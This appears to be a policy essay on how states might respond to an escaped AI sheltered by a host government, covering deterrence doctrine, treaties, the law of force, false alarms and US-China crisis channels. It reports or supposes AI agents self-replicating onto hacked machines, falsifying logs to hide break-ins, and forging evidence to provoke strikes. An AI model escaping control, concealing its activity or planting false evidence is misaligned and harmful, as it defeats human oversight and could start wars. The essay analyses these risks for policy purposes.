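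The lower steps would be much less useful against an escaped AI, because they work best on an unfinished project. Spoiling a training run can leave a rival with a poor model after months of work, but an escaped AI has already finished its training. Corrupting one copy of its weights doesn't affect the others, and stealing the weights leaves the host with its own copy. Damaging chips or cooling systems would still slow the AI down.

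Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that governments cannot protect a large project by burying it. Building underground takes three to five times as long as building a normal data center and could push total costs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Their argument is about the world's largest supercomputers, but a host could keep an AI running on a thousand chips, which might fit in an existing bunker.

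The doctrine fits some hosts badly. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM works only among rational actors, and they want to deal with "rogue regimes" mainly by denying them chips. They would therefore rely on export controls against an isolated government with little to lose, which is among the more likely hosts for an escaped AI. The United States or China would fit the doctrine better because each has large, visible data centers. But either could retaliate, and by the time it was sheltering an AI, the threat would already have failed to deter it. Other governments would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power, the situation in which critics see the greatest danger of escalation.

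A government may discover an escaped AI in its data centers without warning, unlike one that chose to start a dangerous AI project. A policy aimed at host governments would therefore need to threaten punishment for sheltering the AI, and give them a few days to report it and get help without penalty. Otherwise, officials who found one might hide it for fear of punishment.

### Treaties with enforcement powers

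A treaty could define more clearly what would justify a response and who would decide. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and colleagues work, published a draft agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would ban the largest training runs and require clusters of more than about 16 advanced chips to be in monitored facilities. Members could act against any country that seemed to be building superintelligence, even one that had not joined. They could begin with sanctions and go as far as destroying the hardware.

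Sixteen advanced chips could run about eight copies of the larger model that copied itself in Palisade's tests. A host could keep several such clusters in different buildings and stay below the limit in each, unless inspectors could show that the clusters were working together. A lower limit would catch more of them, but inspectors would have to visit many more universities and small companies.

The draft is mainly about preventing people from creating new AI. Barnett and colleagues point out that limits on training matter less once somebody has trained a dangerous system, and governments then have to control where it runs. A treaty meant for this problem would have to make sheltering an escaped AI a violation in itself, regardless of how many chips are involved.

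A treaty could instead use a capability as the trigger. Barnett and colleagues give autonomous replication as an example, and think defining such thresholds would still take significant work. Palisade's results show how quickly a threshold could become outdated. Suppose a treaty had restricted any model that copied another onto a hacked machine in more than half of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 would have been well below the limit, and Opus 4.6, an ordinary commercial product released three months later, would have been well above it. Governments would have had to restrict a popular product or change the treaty.

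Hendrycks and colleagues are skeptical of agreements to halt AI development because militaries want the abilities that such agreements would restrict, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think governments would break such a treaty unless it were backed by the threat of force. MIRI's draft treaty includes force, which answers part of this objection, but its members would have to be willing to use force.

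The African Union's founding treaty gives it the right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015, during a violent political crisis in Burundi, the Union's Peace and Security Council authorized a force of 5,000 and gave the government 96 hours to accept it. Burundi refused. At a summit the next month, African leaders decided not to send troops without Burundi's consent, even though every government involved had joined the treaty that allowed intervention.

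### What the law allows

A government does not need United Nations approval to stop its own companies from selling chips to a host, although trade agreements may complicate such a ban. The law on cyber operations is less settled. France holds that breaking into computers on its territory can violate its sovereignty even if nothing is damaged, while Britain has said that international law contains no such specific rule.

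Force is much more restricted. The UN Charter forbids it against another state unless the Security Council authorizes it or the attacking state is defending itself. A state can also consent to force on its own territory, but a host that wanted to keep an AI would not. A vote in Congress may settle whether an American president can attack under American law, but it does not affect whether the attack is legal under international law. A treaty among other countries also cannot take away the rights of a host that never signed it.

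The Security Council could in theory authorize a response now and use the snapback method so that a later veto could not stop it. Iran accepted that method as part of a bargain, and the method applied only to Iran. The five permanent members have little reason to give up their vetoes over a rule that might one day apply to them. They might agree to a rule that exempted them, but it would not cover the countries with the most chips.

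Article 51 of the UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a cyberattack could count if it did as much harm as bombs, for instance by causing deaths in hospitals. No court has ruled on whether an AI that nobody directs can commit an armed attack. An AI merely copying itself almost certainly would not count as committing one. So the legal case for a strike is weakest at the start, when a strike has the best chance of working.

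Some governments claim a right to strike first if an attack is imminent. The traditional test comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who was writing about a British raid of 1837 on the steamboat *Caroline*. He required the need for self-defense to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Officials could plan a strike years ahead and still meet this test, because it concerns the danger at the time of the strike. But they would have to show that a particular attack was coming, and a general fear of what an escaped AI might do would not be enough.

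Britain and the United States have adopted a looser view, under which one consideration is whether a state will get another chance to act. This view suits the case of a sheltered AI, where the worry is that the chance to stop it will soon be gone. It is also open to abuse, and many states reject it. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, arguing that it would soon be too late to act, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

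Even after an armed attack, the victim needs a justification for using force in a country whose government did not carry out the attack. The United States argues that the victim may use force there if that government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. It used this argument in 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent. Some allies have made similar claims, while other governments, including Mexico's and Brazil's, have objected that the UN Charter contains no such exception. The doctrine would fit a state-sheltered AI well, since the host is unwilling by definition. But to show that the host is unwilling, the victim would normally have to ask it to act and give it a chance to do so, and a host with a day's warning could copy the AI.

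## The risks of acting on a hair trigger

A government determined to stop a host from copying the AI would be tempted to strike without warning. It might also want its forces to move as soon as an alarm came in, a hair-trigger response that would leave little time to check whether the alarm was true.

### False alarms

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. A training scenario had got into the live warning computers. The following June, a faulty chip costing less than a dollar caused more false alarms.

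On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, could not yet confirm them, because ground radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon. He reported a false alarm anyway, because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles and did not trust the new system. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

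Independent sensors showed that the 1979 missile warning was false, while in 1983 one man had to judge that for himself. Either warning would have been proved false within about half an hour anyway, when no missiles arrived. Officials facing an AI alarm would have no such deadline. If inspectors search a data center and find no AI, it may be well hidden or may never have been there, so governments could go on believing a false alarm for months.

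AI can also cause the false alarm. Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* relays a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, to examine intelligence on a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then had an AI turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's anonymous sources said aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation after looking more closely at the intelligence and discovering that an AI had helped prepare it.

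People tend to trust computer output, a habit known as automation bias. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, worry that this habit will get worse as AI systems sound more like people who have thought about their answers. In the case of the ship, the official format probably also made people more likely to trust the chatbot's guess, since it looked like any other report.

### Blaming the wrong country

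In February 1998 hackers broke into American military networks while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq for obstructing UN weapons inspectors. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, took about three weeks to trace the break-ins to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old in Israel who had coached them. If the United States had retaliated within hours, it would probably have attacked Iraq.

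Unlike those hackers, the people behind the Olympic Destroyer malware tried to frame someone else. On 9 February 2018 it disrupted Wi-Fi and ticketing at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of it resembled the work of North Korean hackers. One of the closest matches was a hidden record of the tools used to build the program. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that this record did not fit the rest of the code and concluded that someone had copied it from older North Korean malware. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

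An AI might learn to plant clues like these. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the possibility of a "fog of war machine", an AI that generates elaborate deceptions to mask what is really happening. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face already tried a crude form of concealment, falsifying logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

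Forging evidence to start a war would be a much bigger step, and no AI is known to have tried it. But an escaped AI could plant signs of its presence in the data centers of the government hunting it most effectively, in the hope that a third country would bomb them. A human government could frame a rival in the same way. Either plot would work best if the deceived country had promised to strike quickly, because each extra day would give investigators a chance to notice inconsistencies in the evidence.

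Even if nobody drops a bomb, a government that guesses wrong may turn against a country whose help it needs, as RAND's exercise suggested.

### Timetables

On 23 July 1914, almost four weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept ten demands. Serbia accepted most of them just before the deadline. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July anyway. Russia, which backed Serbia, ordered general mobilization on 30 July, and the next day Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France before Russia's larger army was ready, so every day of Russian mobilization made waiting more dangerous for Germany. By 4 August German troops were in Belgium, on their way to France, and Britain had joined the war.

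On 1 August 1914 the German emperor, Wilhelm II, tried to change the war plan. A telegram from London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war, so he asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The telegram turned out to be based on a misunderstanding. After the war, the general who had run the military railways wrote a book arguing that the army could have turned east.

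Historians disagree about how much the timetables mattered. A. J. P. Taylor argued that they caused the war because the generals' plans, drawn up for speed, left politicians no time to negotiate. Fritz Fischer blamed Germany's leaders, who in his view were willing to risk a European war to expand. Marc Trachtenberg examined the mobilizations and concluded that political leaders knew mobilizing was likely to lead to war and did not lose control to their generals. Christopher Clark spreads responsibility among all the main powers.

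These explanations suggest different precautions in a response to an AI. If Taylor is right, leaders need a plan they can halt halfway. If Fischer or Trachtenberg is right, such a plan won't help when leaders don't want to halt, and an automatic rule might even give them an excuse. Austria-Hungary's leaders wrote their ultimatum expecting Serbia to reject it. A government that wanted a war could similarly give a host 72 hours to prove that it had deleted every copy of an AI, which no host could do.

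One side's timetable can also trigger the other's. If a host puts its air defenses on alert when a 72-hour clock starts, the other side may think the host is about to move the AI, and strike earlier than planned. Erskine and Miller point to automated responses to cyberattacks as one way countries could slide into a conflict nobody chose. Each step that governments automate leaves people fewer chances to ask what the other side meant.

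### What a host does when it expects a strike

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described two armed men, a homeowner and a burglar, who meet in the dark. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A small chance that one man will shoot gives the other a reason to shoot first, which makes the first man more nervous.

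The governments pressing a host would fear that it was about to copy the AI, while the host would fear being bombed. The host's safest move would be to make copies and spread them out. It might also deny having the AI, which would rule out inspections and any deal based on them. If it had been saving the AI's hacking skills for a war, it might use them at once, before a strike took them away. The other governments could see the start of any of these moves as proof that they had to attack immediately.

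Schelling's remedy in the nuclear case was to protect each side's weapons well enough that neither had to hurry. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. The same remedy would work badly here, because although well-hidden copies of the AI would make its host calmer, those copies are what the other governments want to prevent.

Iraq offers some evidence of how a host state might react to a strike. After Israel bombed its unfinished reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear work into secret facilities and expanded the staff from hundreds to thousands. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before the raid and committed to one afterwards. Others credit the raid with delaying an Iraqi bomb. Both may be true, since a strike can destroy a known site and lead the state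 to hide the next one. Iraq needed many years to rebuild, but a host could copy an AI's weights in an afternoon.

Measures that protect an AI from attack can also look like attempts to hide one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller lists concealing and hardening facilities among the ways a state could discourage attacks on its AI projects, because an attacker would then expect to fail. A government might bury a legal data center for that reason. The digging would look much the same to foreign intelligence agencies as preparations to shelter an escaped AI.

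### What one alarm is worth

Suppose governments receive 1,000 alarms about sheltered AIs, and 20 of them, or 2 percent, are real. Investigators check each alarm with a test that is right 95 percent of the time, whether the alarm is real or false.

The test confirms 19 of the 20 real alarms. It also wrongly confirms 5 percent of the 980 false ones, which is 49. Of the 68 alarms that pass, only 19 are real:

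19 ÷ (19 + 49) = 28%

Real cases are so rare in the example that even a test that is 95 percent accurate leaves a 72 percent chance of attacking an innocent country.

Now investigators give those 68 alarms a second check, equally accurate and completely independent of the first. It confirms about 18 of the 19 real ones and 2.5 of the 49 false ones:

18.05 ÷ (18.05 + 2.45) = 88%

Requiring both checks has a cost, because governments now miss about two of the 20 real cases instead of one.

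Nobody knows what share of alarms are real, and the chance that the AI is there, even after checks confirm an alarm, depends heavily on that share. If one alarm in a thousand is real, the chance is only 27 percent after two independent checks. If one in five is real, it is 83 percent after a single check. A government with good reasons to suspect a particular host would start from a higher share than one scanning the whole world for odd network traffic.

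The second check may also repeat the first one's mistake. Two intelligence agencies might rely on the same informant. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile weapons laboratories there rested largely on one man, code-named Curveball. Two teams might also give the same logs to the same AI model. The table assumes that the second check copies the first result in some share of cases and is independent in the rest.

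| How often the second check copies the first | Chance that a twice-confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Never | 88% |
| 10% of the time | 72% |
| 50% of the time | 42% |
| Always | 28% |

Even 10 percent copying almost triples the number of false alarms that survive both checks, from 2.5 to about 7. An AI that forged evidence would try to push governments towards the bottom row by planting the same story everywhere it expected investigators to look, and ten confirmations might then be no better evidence than one.

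The best second check is therefore one that could fail only for a different reason from the first. In 1979 the computers' mistake did not affect the satellites and radars. If investigators suspected an AI because of unusual network traffic, they would learn more by checking the data center's electricity use or talking to someone who worked there than by analyzing the same traffic again.

### When to wait for another check

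Waiting also has a price, because a real AI can use the time. Let p be the chance, on the evidence so far, that the alarm is true. F is the harm of striking if the alarm is false. W is the extra harm of waiting if it is true, including the risk that the next check wrongly clears the host. If the next check would expose 95 percent of false alarms, it is worth waiting for when

(1 − p) × 0.95 × F > p × W

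The left side is the expected harm that another check would prevent, and the right side is the expected harm from the delay. The numbers below are invented. Waiting for one more check does 20 units of harm if the AI is real, while a mistaken strike does 100 units against a weak host and 1,000 against a host that could start a major war.

| Evidence so far | Chance that the alarm is true | Harm prevented by waiting, weak host | Harm prevented by waiting, strong host | Cost of waiting |
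|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 28% | 68 | 685 | 6 |
| Two independent checks | 88% | 11 | 114 | 18 |
| Three independent checks | 99.3% | 0.7 | 7 | 20 |

Under these assumptions, a government should not strike either host after one check. After two, it has enough evidence to strike the weak host but should wait for a third check before striking the strong one.

W would change during a crisis. An hour's delay could matter a great deal while only one copy of the AI exists, but that would probably be in the first hours, when governments know least. By the time even a fast strike was ready, a host that wanted spare copies would probably have had them for over a week, so one more day of checking would make little difference. A day's delay may also do little harm if the AI is still confined to one large data center and the host doesn't know that anyone is watching. Waiting is very dangerous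 when there is good evidence that the AI is about to do something terrible.

A nuclear-armed host changes the problem in a second way. It might retaliate even if the alarm was true. More checks reduce the chance of a mistake, but they can't reduce that danger. A strike therefore has to pass another test:

p × D > R

D is the damage that the strike would prevent if the AI is there, and R is the expected harm from retaliation. If there is a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that would do 10,000 units of harm, R is 500. If the AI is expected to do 300 units of damage, the strike would be wrong even if p, the probability that the AI is there, were 100 percent.

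The attacker could try to reduce R by destroying the host's nuclear weapons first. James Fearon, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even far more advanced AI would not make such an attack reliable against a well-prepared opponent, which could use decoys, keep systems off networks and vary where it puts its weapons. Nobody could rehearse the attack realistically either. Force is therefore an option against a nuclear host only if the AI threatens something comparable to nuclear war and the strike would stop it. A strike probably wouldn't stop the AI once copies had spread to other countries.

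### The dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Critics have raised several of these dangers against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the doctrine of threatening to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project. In the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, each side holds back because the other can still retaliate after being attacked. They consider MAIM closer to preventive war, because it threatens an attack before a rival has finished building its AI, and they warn that the victim might well hit back.

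Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centers give rivals a poor idea of how far a project has got, since better methods can produce a strong model on less hardware. A government could miss a real breakthrough or sabotage a harmless project that it had misread. False alarms are harder to avoid because no one has agreed on what should count as a warning sign.

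Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They defend the threat as a way to discourage reckless projects and get rivals to agree on limits, so that nobody has to carry it out. They also think governments can learn enough about large AI projects for deterrence to work without perfect information. Hendrycks and colleagues had already acknowledged in the original paper that stability "could require care" to maintain, and that pursuing a decisive breakthrough could tempt rivals to act before their chance disappeared.

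The reply is more convincing for the projects MAIM was designed for than for a sheltered AI. A superpower's training project may take months and occupy an enormous site, so rivals have time to look again, complain and negotiate. An escaped AI might be a file on a drive and a few hundred chips, so governments would have much less to look for and would feel they had much less time. In the later RAND volume, Mueller adds that a leader may attack because of a mistaken belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage.

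### Quick steps that someone can undo

One safeguard is to limit fast action to steps a government can reverse. Within hours of an alarm, it could hold back chip shipments, block traffic from suspicious addresses and ask cloud companies to suspend accounts. If the alarm proved false, the government could undo these steps and pay for the losses.

This rule would have worked well in Solar Sunrise. Blocking the suspicious connections would have been as useful against three teenagers as against Iraq, and nobody would have had to identify the attacker first. The rule would also have limited the harm from blaming North Korea for Olympic Destroyer, provided the response stopped at something like a freeze on accounts.

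Some steps are harder to undo than they look. Congress had to intervene to loosen the sanctions on India and Pakistan in 1998. A cyberattack on a data center might also shut down a hospital that used it, and patients could die before the power was restored. The opponent also has to know that a step is temporary. Russia's leaders at first hoped that mobilizing part of their army in 1914 would serve as a warning, but German generals counted the days until it was ready to fight. A country whose internet connections suddenly failed might think that an invasion was starting. The government responsible would need to announce what it had done and its conditions for stopping.

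Reversible measures are also too weak to stop an AI in a host state's data center. They mainly make it harder for the AI to use computers elsewhere, which still helps because the spread of copies abroad is the danger that develops fastest.

### A second party and an expiry date

Governments could require a second party to confirm the alarm before a strike or any other irreversible step. As the calculation shows, this helps only if the second party has evidence of its own. An ally that agrees after reading the accuser's intelligence report adds very little. The most convincing confirmation would come from a country that does not want the host punished, for example if China confirmed an American claim about one of China's partners. Such a country would also be the hardest to persuade, and it might delay its answer to help the host. If the United States or China were the host, neither could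 serve as a neutral check on the other.

The case of the Chinese ship suggests that officials should check the evidence for a report before moving any forces. In that case, several people handled the report, but officials examined the evidence behind it only when the operation was about to start. Asking for the original evidence earlier would have taken little time.

Automatic expiry deals with a different problem. In 1914 the deadlines led towards war unless somebody intervened. Leaders could authorize a strike for only 72 hours, after which their forces would have to stand down unless the leaders approved it again with fresh evidence. A temporary embargo could lapse in the same way. Automatic expiry would have helped in July 1914 if Taylor was right about the timetables, but hardly at all if the leaders wanted war.

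Expiry creates bad incentives of its own. As the 72 hours run out, officials who fear losing their permission may use it. A host could also try to hold out until the permission expires. Quick renewal would reduce both problems, but if renewal becomes a formality, expiry no longer protects anyone. Expiry also doesn't guard against a mistake made in the first hour.

### Crisis channels

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that important messages could take many hours to arrive and be decoded. India and Pakistan already had a hotline when fighting broke out after the Pahalgam attack, and the fighting ended in May 2025 after senior officers of the two armies spoke on it.

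But a government can decline to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused the call.

The United States and China have been trying to set up a channel for AI emergencies for about three years. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 summit in California. At talks in Switzerland the next year, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and complained about export controls. But in November 2024 the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments.

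The United States and China announced the channel in September 2026, after a summit in Washington. The White House called it a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese statement said "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference in wording matters less than what neither side specified. The White House announcement gave no start date and did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

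Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a threshold for notifying the other government. He suggested that an AI agent getting into websites without permission in either country could be a trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the focus to be on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's much lower threshold would have covered OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 if they had entered Chinese systems, but Chan's might not have.

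玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the next US-China talks should settle which cases of escape or lost control the two sides must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. The time limit would matter most. OpenAI took 30 days after discovering the Medicare breach to tell Australia, and a hotline between presidents would be no use if the company involved had not told its own government.

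Progress since September has been slow. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, again said that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week and announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Officials from both countries were due to discuss AI again on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As far as public reports show, the channel was not yet operating when the leaders left Shenzhen.

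Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appears in none of the written statements from the meeting. It would rule out a fully automatic strike if both countries kept to it. But humans were involved at every stage of the operation against the Chinese ship, and the operation still nearly went ahead.

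A working channel would help most with an accident. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche asked how the United States or China could assure the other that a break-in by AI agents was not a deliberate attack (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). A phone call alone would not be enough, since an attacker could make the same call. The country the agents came from could offer evidence, such as logs, the accounts the agents had used and a way to confirm that they had stopped. This evidence would be easier to believe if the two sides had agreed beforehand on what to send.

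A government that was knowingly sheltering an AI could use the same channel to deny everything or to stall while it copied the AI. If the host were a third country, an American hotline to Beijing would reach it only if China agreed to pass on the message.
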